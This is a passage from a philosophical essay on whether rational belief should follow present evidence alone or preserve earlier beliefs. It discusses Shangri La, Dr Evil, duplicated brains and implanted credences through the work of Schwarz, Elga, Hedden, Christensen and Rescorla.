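A defender could instead accept the predicted rise and call it an ideal the watcher cannot meet. Because of the reset, she cannot have a credence near 1 in one case and 1/2 in the others, just as she cannot remember everything she has learned. Schwarz replies that remembering everything would be good if she could do it, but nobody should aspire to a credence in Blue that is bound to rise whatever she sees.

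All of this depends on the reset. Schwarz considers a version in which the experimenter implants only vivid experiences of an empty chest. He says that someone who saw the treasure in the red chest should dismiss those experiences and keep believing it is there. If she knows her beliefs are safe, a defender of historical evidence can agree, because she learned on Monday where the treasure was and has not lost that belief. Her credence in Blue will end at 1 if the treasure is in the blue chest and at 0 if it is not, which averages to the 1/3 she started with. A defender who counts only remembered experiences as evidence cannot say this and has to tell her to raise her credence in Blue to 1/2, although she saw the treasure in the red chest and still believes it is there.

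## Whether belief should follow present evidence alone

Weatherson lets a person's past evidence support her current beliefs, and so did Schwarz at first. In 2008, in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz proposed replacing the Present Evidence Principle, under which only a person's current evidence matters, with a weaker Evidence Principle, under which earlier evidence matters too. The two principles differ only for people who have lost evidence, such as the Mountain traveller. She once saw the mountains, so the Evidence Principle allows her to stay certain of her route.

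By 2025, Schwarz was defending the conservative principle. In its more exact form, it applies to claims whose truth value will not change, such as how a coin landed. Suppose a person's credence in such a claim A does not depend on whether she is about to learn E. If she then learns E and nothing else, she should keep that credence:

If Cr₁(A | E is about to be true) = Cr₁(A), then Cr₂(A) = Cr₁(A)

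A special case, which Schwarz calls "Expected News is No News", covers information that a person knew she would receive. Both travellers know on the road what they will experience at the gate, so each should keep the credence she had before she arrived.

Schwarz allows for exceptions. Some beliefs help make themselves true, as when a patient's confidence speeds her recovery. People sometimes acquire new concepts, or get a chance to improve their beliefs without using relevant evidence. They may also have reason to doubt their own rationality, the exception that matters most to someone who fears manipulation.

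When the guardians change only the evidence, the Evidence Principle and the conservative principle agree about both travellers. They disagree when the guardians implant a credence, because the Sea traveller's earlier evidence still favours the Sea, while the conservative principle starts from the implanted credence.

### Two robots with different memories

Schwarz (2008) compares two models of the tennis-ball robot. The Conservative model keeps information in its register until it encounters evidence against that information. The Cartesian model erases its register at every instant and rewrites it from its current sensor readings. If a Cartesian robot sees a basket in the corner and then turns round to collect a ball, it loses its record of the basket.

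The Conservative model will collect more balls. Schwarz considers whether the task rewards irrationality, as a powerful predictor might reward people for making irrational choices. He thinks it doesn't, because the Conservative model would have the more accurate picture of its surroundings in almost any reasonable situation. He concludes only that handling information in the Conservative way is not irrational. If that is right, the Present Evidence Principle is false, since the Conservative model relies on information that its current evidence no longer supports.

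The reader who objected that the register is itself present evidence was questioning this last step. Schwarz's definition of evidence excludes the register, but a defender of the Present Evidence Principle can count all stored information as evidence. The Conservative robot is then following its present evidence, so the example doesn't count against the principle. But the Mountain traveller's certainty is stored information too, so she also follows her present evidence if she stays certain. A defender who uses this definition must therefore give up the argument that her credence should be 1/2.

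A defender could instead count as evidence only the fact *that* the register contains a certain entry, as a scientist treats the reading on a dial. A robot could then trust its entries to the extent that entries are generally accurate, and in most rooms it would behave like the Conservative model. But it would have to inspect its own register, which Schwarz's robots cannot do. The traveller can introspect, but she would find the same feeling of conviction whichever way she came, so introspection gives her no evidence about the coin.

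A better reply is that the Cartesian robot is badly designed, but that doesn't imply that any of its beliefs is irrational. Once the register is empty, the robot has no evidence about where the basket is, so it is right to have no opinion. The example shows that losing information is bad, which nobody denies, but it doesn't show what a believer should think after losing it.

### Building a duplicate brain

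In 2025, Schwarz argued that a person who follows her present evidence may throw away information she could have kept. In his main example, Vat, a woman starts building a duplicate of her brain on Monday and keeps it alive in a vat. On Friday, she finishes the duplicate and switches it on, and it now has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. How confident should she be that she is the ordinary person and not the brain in the vat?

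Schwarz derives an answer of about 1/2 from three assumptions about her evidence:

- *Copies*: her evidence makes it highly probable that there are two such brains, one in an ordinary body and one in a vat, and that she has one of them.
- *Moderate Internalism*: if two subjects in the same world are internally alike, her evidence either leaves open that she is each of them or rules out both.
- *Self-Locating Indifference*: if her evidence leaves open two positions in the same world, it makes them equally probable.

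He thinks she should nevertheless stay confident that she is the ordinary person. She was rationally confident of this on Monday and has learned nothing relevant since.

One could reject Self-Locating Indifference and say that evidence always favours being an ordinary person, perhaps by 100 to 1. The woman's credence that she is ordinary should then be about 0.99. But if she was more than 99% sure on Monday that she intended to build the brain, she should still be more than 99% sure on Friday that she once had this intention, which the duplicate never had. One could also reject Moderate Internalism and say that an ordinary person's evidence rules out being a brain in a vat. Schwarz then changes the example so that the woman uses a giant scanner and printer to copy her whole kitchen, including herself at the table, and no brain is in a vat.

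In another variant, aliens build a perfect duplicate of Earth. Ten years later, they turn everyone on the original Earth into brains in vats but leave the people on the duplicate alone. Everyone knows the plan. According to the conservative principle, people on the original Earth should stay confident that they are on the original Earth, and so should become confident after ten years that they are brains in vats. A general bias against that hypothesis would favour the opposite conclusion. Evidence can agree with the conservative principle in all these cases only if it includes facts about a person's past, and Schwarz uses the Three Chests case to object to including them.

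### Four arguments for keeping the earlier belief

Schwarz gives four reasons why the woman should not become unsure who she is. The simplest is that she would violate the conservative principle. He grants that this settles little by itself, because the idea that belief should fit the evidence is also attractive, and on direct intuition alone he would call it a tie. The principle governs how the woman's Monday beliefs should develop, so it does not apply to the duplicate, who had no beliefs on Monday.

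Schwarz also argues that her beliefs would become less accurate, and that she could have foreseen this. On Monday, she knows where she was born and where she went to school. If she comes to think that she may be the duplicate, she loses this knowledge. The Brier loss measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If she stays certain that she is an ordinary person, her loss is 0. If her credence drops to 1/2, her loss is 0.25.

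This calculation leaves out the duplicate. If both are certain that they are ordinary people, the woman's loss is 0 and the duplicate's is 1. If both are unsure, each has a loss of 0.25, so doubt increases the woman's loss but reduces the total from 1 to 0.5. The argument from accuracy therefore works only if we judge the policy by its effect on the person who existed on Monday.

The third argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the woman has copied her whole body and its surroundings, as in the kitchen example. On Monday, a bookmaker sells her, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday, she thinks she may well be the duplicate, who never went to school, so the ticket is worth only about $0.50 to her. The bookmaker offers her $0.60 for it and she accepts. She has a certain loss of $0.30, which she could have predicted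 and avoided, and Schwarz concludes that something must be wrong with her beliefs.

Buying back the ticket for $0.60 is equivalent to selling her a second ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if she never went to school. The bookmaker can offer this second ticket to the duplicate too, so he doesn't need to know which is which. But the duplicate wins the bet and makes $0.60, so the bookmaker loses $0.30 overall. Schwarz acknowledges that the bookmaker might not make a sure profit, but says his argument doesn't need one because what matters is the woman's own loss. Like the accuracy argument, this one has to ignore the duplicate's gain.

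We can also make both arguments about Shangri La, where there is no duplicate. If the guardians change only the evidence, travellers who keep their beliefs are right on either route and have a loss of 0, while those who switch to a credence of 1/2 have a loss of 0.25. The argument from accuracy is therefore stronger here than in Vat.

The betting argument is less clear. Suppose the Mountain traveller pays $0.90 on the road for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and a bookmaker inside offers everyone a $1 ticket on tails for $0.40. If the travellers switch to a credence of 1/2 in heads, they all buy the second ticket. The bookmaker gains $0.30 from each Mountain traveller across the two bets but loses $0.60 to each Sea traveller. To be sure of a profit, he must remember which way each of them came, and losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. Schwarz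 could answer that the traveller knew her route as well as the bookmaker did when she was on the road, and that nothing forced her to give up the belief.

His last argument is about deliberate self-deception, as in Three Chests. The woman worried about a lump in her neck could have someone make 100 copies of her, all with harmless lumps. Afterwards she should be at least 99% confident that she is one of the copies, and therefore that her lump is harmless. Schwarz thinks no rational person could reassure herself this way, since building copies has no bearing on her health.

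A defender can reply that the woman is no more confident than before that the *original* woman's lump is harmless, and has only become unsure whether she is that woman. But this reply doesn't work for Schwarz's next case, in which a person changes her mind about something unrelated to who she is.

In Fission Gamble, an experimenter has 100 identical rooms, a coin with a 99% chance of landing heads, and a machine that divides a person into exact copies. He puts a woman and her friend Pedro to sleep and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, he makes 99 copies of Pedro, puts one in each of 99 rooms, and puts the woman in the remaining room. If it lands tails, he makes 99 copies of the woman instead, and Pedro gets the remaining room. When she wakes up, she can tell that she isn't Pedro or one of his copies. If she treats the 100 rooms as equally likely positions, the probability of not being a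 Pedro is 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails. Her credence in heads should then be:

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

So her credence drops from 0.99 to 0.5, even though she wakes up knowing exactly what she expected to know. Schwarz thinks it should stay at 0.99. We can also assume that she keeps all the evidence she had when she fell asleep, so the case answers the complaint that Vat is merely an unfortunate loss of information.

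Schwarz's treatments of the two cases are in some tension. In Fission Gamble, he says that every product of fission counts as "you" when deciding how beliefs should develop, whatever the truth about personal identity. In Vat, the duplicate must not count as "you", which he admits is not obvious. He suggests that the builders could start with many copies of Pedro's brain and change them at random until one happens to match the woman's, in which case that brain would not have got its beliefs from her.

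### Dr Evil

The best-known argument for the opposite verdict is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false messages. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where it is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga thinks Dr Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr Evil, and should therefore surrender. Schwarz thinks he should remain confident that he is Dr Evil.

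In Elga's argument, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while a man called Al sleeps, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate both wake up. Al's credence in heads should be 0.1, and it should still be 0.1 if he learns that he is Al. Elga's more controversial claim is that it should also be 0.1 if Al instead learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. These claims imply that Al should be as confident that he is Al as that he is the duplicate.

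To support the controversial claim, Elga describes a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it landed tails. If Al should trust his memories of being Al, he should wake up and think "I made it!" Elga finds this absurd, since Al could work out in advance that whoever woke up would think it.

Let p be Al's credence that he is Al when both men wake up. After he learns the disjunction, his credence in heads should be 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)). This is 0.1 only if p is 1/2, so anyone who thinks p should be higher has no reason to accept Elga's claim. If p is 1, Al should become certain of heads. Al himself is always right when he reasons this way, but the duplicate would be wrong, and the duplicate is the one who wakes up nine times in ten. Whether this is a good policy for Al therefore depends again on whether the duplicate's errors count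 against it.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to the indifference principle on other grounds. He argues that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to lead to incoherence in paradoxical cases. He also finds problems with Elga's concept of evidence.

Elga acknowledges that his principle has an uncomfortable consequence. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. He would then have been confident that he was one of those brains and would have refused to surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race", but he keeps his principle. Schwarz's fourth argument relies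 on this kind of manipulation.

Elga still allows some trust in memory. He assumes that Dr Evil knows people can copy memories but cannot make them up. Dr Evil can therefore trust that his memories are an accurate record of Dr Evil's life, and doubt only that the life was his. Elga compares Dr Evil to someone who knows she has received another person's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She should believe that somebody held the bear but that she didn't. Someone who suspects that a memory was implanted may therefore still learn something from it, if she knows how the manipulator got it.

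### Rationality at a moment

Elga's verdict fits what Sarah Moss, whom Schwarz cites, calls time-slice epistemology, the view that a person's mental state at a time fully determines whether she is rational at that time. Hedden defends a version of this view in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed at other times, and that her opinions about her own past or future beliefs should play the same role as her opinions about other people's beliefs.

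One of Hedden's reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman enters a teletransporter in New York. It scans and vaporizes her body, and exact duplicates appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can work out what the duplicates should believe from their evidence alone, without settling this question. Conditionalization makes a person's new credences depend on her own earlier ones, so to apply it we would have to settle the question first.

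Hedden's other reason is that a rational person believes what is sensible given her perspective on the world, and her perspective consists of her present mental states. In Shangri La, this leads him to the same credence as Arntzenius, 1/2. Someone might object that the Mountain traveller still knows her route. Hedden replies that her belief is not safe, because if the coin had landed the other way, which could easily have happened, she would have believed falsely that she came by the Mountains. But this is true only if the guardians implant a credence. If they change only the evidence and she keeps her beliefs, she would have believed correctly that she came by the Sea. Hedden's reply therefore depends on which of these the guardians do, and Arntzenius's story leaves that open.

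Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule about a single time. Let P be the ur-prior, the rational credence function of someone who has not yet taken in any contingent information, and let E be all the evidence a person has at t. Then:

Crₜ(H) = P(H | E)

If she only ever gains evidence, the rule gives the same results as ordinary conditionalization. If she forgets some, the rule bases her credences on the evidence she still has. It also explains why a physicist who switches theories at every meal is irrational, since his evidence doesn't change and at most one of his opinions can fit it. But this explanation requires Hedden's thesis that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion, and he admits that repeated attempts to find formal rules that single out one ur-prior have failed. For readers who reject the thesis, he mentions a fallback rule that a person should never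 be *disposed* to abandon her current credences for others.

Hedden compares Dutch books over time with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Neither is irrational. Similarly, the woman's trades on Monday and Saturday each look good to her at the time, though together they lose $0.30. Groups of people can lose money in the same way. A bookmaker can sell a ticket to someone who is certain of a claim and buy one like it more cheaply from her undecided colleague, and nobody thinks the two must therefore agree. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, credit this point about groups to David Christensen. They agree with him that people are under no general pressure to keep their credences coherent over time, but argue that there is such pressure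 in particular cases.

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, asks why a person's own past beliefs should get special treatment. He imagines meeting a professional ichthyologist at a party. He has a device that scans both their brains until it finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, then replaces his belief with hers. He has no prior reason to think that any particular belief of his is defective, but he should still use the device because she knows more about fish. If the other person knows less, he should leave it off. If they know exactly as much, Christensen thinks it doesn't matter whether he uses it, so the fact that a belief is already his gives him no reason to keep it.

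If the person whose belief the device replaces has inferred many other beliefs from it, he may end up contradicting himself, so Christensen limits the device to isolated facts, such as how many species of trout there are. The person may also remember that he used to believe something else. Christensen admits that he cannot remove this problem, but he doesn't think it undermines the intuition. He says beliefs are ordinarily stable because people store most of what they have learned in them. He has forgotten how he learned that India has more people than the United States, but he has good reason to think that he learned it reliably. He should therefore go on believing it, because learning is worth preserving whether he or someone else did it.

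Christensen's device implants credences, though its user chooses to switch it on. Whether using it is rational depends on how reliable the source is, and that seems the right test for a manipulator too. But his example supports replacing a belief with one that is at least as likely to be accurate. The Mountain traveller who lowers her credence to 1/2 gives up what she learned on the road and gets nothing in return. Christensen's argument implies that she has no reason to keep her belief just because it is hers, but it doesn't settle whether she should keep it because it came from looking at the mountains.

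We can also think of a person as a chain of momentary believers, each of whom learns from the one before. Past selves are then a source of information, as other people are, and usually reliable enough that each believer can adopt her predecessor's opinions unchanged. At the gate, the traveller knows that her predecessor was certain of one route or the other but cannot tell which, so her credence in each route should be 1/2. No believer in the chain violates conditionalization, because each updates the same prior on what she can infer from her connections to the others. But this assumes that each believer gets her predecessor's opinions only by inference. If the guardians change only the evidence, the traveller still has her earlier belief after the gate, without having to infer it.

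### Norms for a process

Schwarz answers that his critics misunderstand what a rule like conditionalization requires. According to him, the rule governs a process, and a person's earlier credences matter because the process starts from them. She doesn't need to be able to look them up, any more than the Conservative robot needs to inspect its register. His critics instead imagine someone who wakes up, looks over several credence functions, including her own old one, and has to choose which to update. In that situation it would indeed be odd to favour her own.

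He also argues that it would be strange to do without such rules. He imagines a creature made of one-second segments from the lives of many different rational people, joined in random order. Each segment is perfectly rational, but we would not recognize the whole as a rational agent, or even as an agent. Hedden can reply that the segments have different evidence, so their beliefs *should* differ. Hedden says the same about someone whose experiences a demon changes from moment to moment while erasing her memory of the changes. Her beliefs should change completely each time, which he calls bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational.

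A more ordinary example is harder to dismiss. Someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out. She should believe that one apple is left, but to work that out she has to remember that there were two. On a time-slice view, what she should believe depends on whether she still remembers the two apples. If she has forgotten them, she is unlucky but not irrational. Schwarz thinks that forgetting is irrational by the standard of an ideal agent, who never loses information, as is not knowing the answer to a solvable mathematical problem. People with limited minds may do well to forget some things.

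Hedden gives the example of a woman who no longer remembers that she had cereal for breakfast, and holds that it would be crazy for her to remain certain that she did. Schwarz can agree that it would be foolish for her to *conclude* without evidence that she had cereal. But the Mountain traveller never lost her belief, so she doesn't need to draw such a conclusion.

Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, also defends norms over time. She holds that rationality requires coherence both at a time and over time. People's beliefs should fit together at any one moment, and people should continue to respect the evidence they have received as they adapt to new evidence. In the traditional Bayesian picture, as Carr describes it, rational people keep their old certainties and conditionalize on what they learn, so the Mountain traveller would stay certain. Schwarz cites Carr to support his doubt that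 the demands we make on people over time could be derived from rules about single moments.

The process view is less useful to anyone who wants advice. Suppose the traveller stops inside the gate and asks herself what to believe. Hedden can tell her to list her evidence and work out what it supports, whereas Schwarz can only say that she was right not to change her mind if she had no relevant news. This is a reasonable way to judge how her beliefs have changed, but she may not be able to use it, because an implanted feeling of conviction can mislead her about what she believed a moment ago.

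Part of the dispute is therefore about what a theory of rationality is for. If it should describe what a person could work out from her present evidence, her credence should be 1/2. If it should describe how a well-designed mind would handle information, she should keep her belief, at least when nobody can tamper with it.

### When someone knows she may have been manipulated

Hedden's approach gives a person who knows she may have been manipulated one procedure for every case. She should ask how probable her present memories and feelings are on each hypothesis, given what she knows about the setup, and treat her own conviction as one more piece of evidence. The drawback is that people whose minds nobody has touched, such as the Mountain travellers, give up a true belief because of what the guardians do to others.

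Hedden would let the traveller recover her certainty if she found a trustworthy record. He thinks a person should defer to anyone she regards as an expert, meaning someone rational with strictly more evidence than she has. Her earlier self on the road could qualify. If she finds a note in her pocket that she wrote in the mountains, and she knows that the guardians cannot forge or replace such notes, she should adopt the credence it records. The two sides agree about that case and disagree only when the belief has survived without any record of it.

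For someone who follows the conservative principle, a warning that her memories may be false is not enough reason to change her mind. Whether she should depends on what the manipulator could change. If he could change only her memories and feelings, she should keep her earlier belief, provided she expected to have those memories whatever the truth was. If he could also change the belief itself, she has reason to doubt the belief she is starting from, and Schwarz's exception for people who doubt their own rationality may apply. If she has heard only that someone may have altered her "memory", she does not yet know whether she can rely on the conservative principle.

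## When the credence itself is implanted

A Sea traveller who follows the advice to keep a belief until relevant evidence arrives will keep a false one if the guardians also make her certain that she came by the Mountains. She knows what they do to people who come by the Sea, but nothing she experiences at the gate bears on her route. She would give up the belief if she received relevant evidence, but everything she can recall of the journey now fits it.

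*What if I went by the Sea?* shows how costly this can be by changing the coin's bias to 9:1 towards tails, so that about nine journeys in ten go by the Sea. The guardians repeat the experiment many times. Conservative travellers always arrive certain that they came by the Mountains, so they will presumably accept bets that they did, and they will lose 90% of them. A traveller who follows her present evidence can rely only on the coin's bias. Her credence in the Mountains is 0.1, so at even odds she bets on the Sea and wins nine times in ten.

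We can also compare the two policies without bets, using the Brier loss. Suppose the implanted credence is exactly 1. A conservative traveller then has a loss of 0 if she came by the Mountains and 1 if she came by the Sea, which averages 0.9. A traveller who follows her present evidence has credence 0.1 in the Mountains on either route. Her loss is 0.9² = 0.81 if she came by the Mountains and 0.1² = 0.01 if she came by the Sea. Her average loss is (0.1 × 0.81) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09.

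| What the guardians implant | Policy | Loss after a Mountain journey | Loss after a Sea journey | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Keep the earlier belief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence only | Follow present evidence | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Evidence and credence | Keep the earlier belief | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Evidence and credence | Follow present evidence | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Following present evidence leads to the same loss whatever the guardians implant. Keeping the earlier belief works better than following present evidence if they implant only evidence, but much worse if they implant the credence too.

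The bias of the coin affects the size of the losses but not which policy does better. If s is the chance of going by the Sea, conservative travellers with implanted credences have an average loss of s, and those who follow present evidence have an average loss of s(1 − s), which is always smaller. With the original fair coin, the average losses are 0.5 and 0.25. If only one journey in a hundred goes by the Sea, they are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the choice of policy hardly matters.

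A traveller may not know which kind of implant the guardians use. Let r be the chance that they change a Sea traveller's credence as well as her evidence. Keeping the earlier belief then has an average loss of s × r, which is less than s(1 − s) only if r is less than 1 − s. A conservative traveller therefore does better if r is below 0.1 with the biased coin, or below 0.5 with a fair coin.

### Whose fault the false belief is

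Schwarz did not think the 90% losses were too bad. He wrote in 2008 that people unsurprisingly lose bets if they irrationally acquire beliefs that contradict all their evidence, and a belief in the Mountains acquired on the coast road is such a belief. On this defence, the traveller's beliefs went wrong when the guardians interfered with them, and she merely failed to correct them afterwards, so the conservative principle is not to blame.

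This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the principle *produces* the false belief, but it doesn't show that she should keep relying on the belief. Suppose thieves in a port replace nine in ten ships' charts with false ones. A navigator there who knows this is not to blame if her chart is false, but she would be foolish to steer by it.

The defence also fits badly with Schwarz's argument about the tennis-ball robots, where he favoured the Conservative model for its accuracy in almost any reasonable situation. Suppose someone tampers with both robots' registers, adding a false entry for a basket in an empty corner. The Cartesian model erases the entry at the next instant, while the Conservative model drives to the corner and drops the entry only when its sensors detect no basket. If accuracy counts in favour of the Conservative model in an ordinary room, it should count against it in a room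 where people often tamper with registers. Schwarz could reply that such rooms are not reasonable situations, but the traveller knows that her own situation is like this.

Schwarz conceded part of this at the time, saying that the Cartesian does seem to have the better recovery strategy when the guardians implant credences. But that strategy doesn't give the Sea traveller back what she knew on the coast. She was certain of the Sea then, and following her present evidence brings her back only to 0.9, the chance of the Sea before the toss. With a fair coin, it would bring her back only to 1/2.

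### Whether the conservative principle covers implanted beliefs

One could avoid the problem by denying that the conservative principle applies to implanted beliefs. Schwarz states the principle for information that a person *rationally* regarded as irrelevant, and in the Vat case he stipulates that the woman is rationally confident on Monday that she is an ordinary person. The Sea traveller's confidence in the Mountains is not rational in this way, because she has it only as a result of the guardians implanting it.

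But in Schwarz's wording, "rationally" applies to the person's judgement about the new information, and the Sea traveller's judgement about the mountain images is correct. She knows that she would have them on either route, so they neither raise nor lower an implanted credence of 0.99. She can tell that the images are irrelevant from her knowledge of the setup alone, which the guardians haven't altered. If they make her completely certain of heads, no information to which she gives positive credence can be relevant, because none of it can lower a credence of 1. Read literally, then, the principle does cover her, and she should keep the belief.

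We could limit the principle to beliefs that are themselves rational, but nobody could follow the resulting policy. If they could, the Mountain traveller would keep her belief, and the Sea traveller, to whom the principle no longer applied, could use her present evidence and adopt a credence of 0.1 in the Mountains. The average loss would be only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, far lower than under either policy in the table when credences are implanted. But if the guardians have matched the implanted credence to a Mountain traveller's, both travellers arrive with the same credence, the same images and the same knowledge of the setup. A Sea traveller who asks herself whether her belief is rational will conclude that it is, because she will think she formed it by looking at the mountains.

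A Mountain traveller might still insist that the clause gives the right verdict about *her*. She did look at the mountains and nobody has touched her mind, so it seems unfair to judge her by an average that includes people the guardians deceived. Schwarz considers a similar thought in the Sleeping Beauty paper. Suppose Beauty is disposed to become certain that the coin landed heads, however it lands. If it does land heads, her belief is perfectly accurate, but only by luck, and Schwarz thinks this kind of dogmatism is irrational. He suggests that what a person rationally ought to do never depends on features of her environment that could easily have been different, such as the result of a coin toss.

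If the guardians implant credences, conservative travellers resemble this dogmatic Beauty, because they end up certain of heads whichever way the coin lands. If the guardians implant only evidence, the same policy makes them certain of heads when the coin lands heads and of tails when it lands tails, so they aren't right by luck. The Mountain traveller's belief, unlike Beauty's, did come from seeing the mountains, but she would now have the same belief if she had seen the ocean.

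Schwarz draws a further conclusion about Beauty that also applies to the Mountain traveller. If the coin lands heads, nobody interferes with Beauty's mind, and she can update as an ideal agent would. He thinks she still should not, because she can't be sure that nobody has interfered, and so the rules for people whose minds may fail them apply to her even when her mind hasn't failed.

Schwarz considers two responses in the Three Chests case. Someone might keep her beliefs as long as nobody interferes, and say that any false belief she ends up with isn't her fault because the experimenter put it in her brain. Schwarz prefers that she compensate for the threat of interference by updating as if she had learned nothing. He gives this advice for a reset, but implanting a credence that exactly matches the Mountain traveller's has the same effect on her beliefs about the coin. A traveller who compensates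 will have a credence of 0.1 in the Mountains whichever route she takes. Her present evidence supports the same credence, but she has a different reason for adopting it. If the guardians implanted only evidence, her beliefs wouldn't be under threat and she would have nothing to compensate for.

### Conditionalization as a rule about causes

Conditionalization seems to protect implanted beliefs as well, since it starts from whatever credences a person has. In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla argues that philosophers have almost always stated the rule badly. Most describe someone who "learns" or "observes" that E, which suggests that E is true. But people also become certain of things that are false, and Rescorla wants the rule to cover those cases too.

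He also thinks that the usual statements leave out what causes a person's credences to change. Suppose someone has credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. She glimpses it in dim light and becomes 99% confident that it is green and 1% confident that it is blue. The strongest claim she has become certain of is that the vase is blue or green. If she conditionalized on this claim, her credence that it is green would be only 1/2, and she would lose most of the confidence she gained from the glimpse. Her new certainty explains only part of the change in her credences, so she shouldn't update on it alone.

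On Rescorla's version, the rule therefore applies only if a new certainty *mediates* the whole change. Some influence makes the person certain of E, and only that certainty and her old credences directly affect her other new credences. If she also gave E some positive credence beforehand, the rule requires her new credence in any H to equal her old credence in H given E.

Something other than evidence can change a credence. In one of Rescorla's examples, a pill makes someone certain of E. She hasn't learned E and has no evidence for it, but her other beliefs can still adjust to her new certainty coherently or incoherently.

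Suppose a traveller to Shangri La slept through the whole journey. The coin has a 9:1 bias towards the Sea, so her credence that she came by the Mountains is 0.1. She thinks there is a 90% chance that her boots are sandy if she came by the Sea and a 10% chance if she came by the Mountains, so her credence that they are sandy is 0.82. The guardians then slip her a pill whose only direct effect is to make her certain that she came by the Mountains. If her other credences change only through this new certainty, her credence that her boots are sandy should fall to 0.1. If it stays at 0.82, her beliefs have not changed as they should.

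The rule doesn't cover a traveller who watched the ocean and became certain of the Sea, because her old credence in the Mountains was 0. For changes that stop short of certainty, Rescorla offers a parallel version of Richard Jeffrey's rule. The new credence in H is the average of the old credences in H conditional on each possibility, weighted by the new credences in those possibilities. If the pill raises the sleeper's credence in the Mountains only to 0.99, her credence that her boots are sandy should be (0.99 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9), or about 0.11.

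Rescorla denies that someone who has swallowed the pill ought to believe everything that follows from its effect. His rule has wide scope, which means it forbids a *combination* in which a new certainty of E mediates the change in a person's credences but the new credences don't match her old ones given E. It doesn't follow that, once she is certain of E, she ought to have the matching credences. Similarly, a person who has told a lie will contradict herself unless she tells further lies to support it, but that doesn't mean she ought to tell them. If a bump on the head makes a reasonable person certain of something implausible, Rescorla thinks it is hardly clear that she should conditionalize on it.

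According to Rescorla, the rule evaluates the whole process that leads from old credences to new ones. A defective process doesn't imply that the resulting credences are defective. It seems equally plausible that credences can be defective even when the process isn't, since the sleeper's beliefs about her boots may change exactly as the rule requires and still be beliefs she would be better off without.

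The same goes for a Sea traveller with an implanted credence of 0.99. If her other credences change at the gate only because she notices the mountain images, the rule requires her to stay at 0.99. If she then thinks about the guardians and loses confidence in the belief, her credences may be changing for another reason, and the rule may not apply. Rescorla's version therefore doesn't commit her to keeping the implanted belief, but it gives her no reason to abandon it. He accepts that there may be many other rules for changing credences.

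The traveller also couldn't justify building on an implanted credence by citing the proof that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy. Rescorla notes that such arguments work only if a person is certain that she will become certain of something true. A traveller who knows about the pill can't be certain of that.

### Whether Shangri La is a counterexample

Rescorla uses the causal condition to answer Arntzenius's original argument. He grants for the sake of argument that the Mountain traveller's credence in heads should fall from 1 to 1/2 when she arrives. Conditionalization can't produce this fall, so Arntzenius concludes that a rational person can violate the rule. Rescorla replies that a person who doesn't conditionalize may be in a situation that the rule doesn't cover. The traveller's credences change partly because she loses her certainty of heads, and perhaps also her certainty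 that her memories are accurate. Since no new certainty mediates the change, the rule doesn't apply and she can't have violated it.

Rescorla treats ordinary forgetting the same way. Someone is certain on 15 July 2015 that she had granola for breakfast, but a year later she has no idea what she ate that day. Her credence has fallen because she forgot, so a rule about the effects of new certainties doesn't apply. He finds Shangri La more intriguing because it suggests that the mere threat of memory loss can make it rational to give up a certainty.

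The reply works better for forgetting than for the Mountain traveller. She hasn't forgotten anything and nobody has interfered with her, so something else must have made her lose her certainty. An obvious explanation is that she notices she has passed the gate, remembers what the guardians would have done to her on the other route, and becomes unsure which route she took. In that case, her new certainty that she is inside does seem to have caused all the other changes, and she gave positive credence beforehand to being inside. The rule would then apply after all, and she would be violating it.

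Rescorla could say that the threat of memory loss affects her separately from her new certainty that she is inside. But she knew about the threat all along, and it made no difference to her credence on the road. So it is unclear whether he has removed the conflict between conditionalization and Arntzenius's verdict. His reply is more convincing for a Sea traveller who gets an implanted credence, because the guardians change her credences directly rather than through new evidence.

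### Certain of the Mountains and refusing the bet

A conservative traveller who follows evidential decision theory might avoid the losing bets without changing her mind. Schwarz suggests that she would treat her choice as evidence of what she does in the cases where she came by the Sea, and so would refuse to bet much on the Mountains.

Suppose the traveller makes ten journeys to Shangri La with the biased coin, and the guardians make her forget each one before the next begins. (If she remembered them, she would think she had come by the Mountains every time.) On each arrival, a bookmaker offers her a bet in which he pays her $100 if she came by the Mountains and she pays him $100 if she came by the Sea. They settle all the bets at the end.

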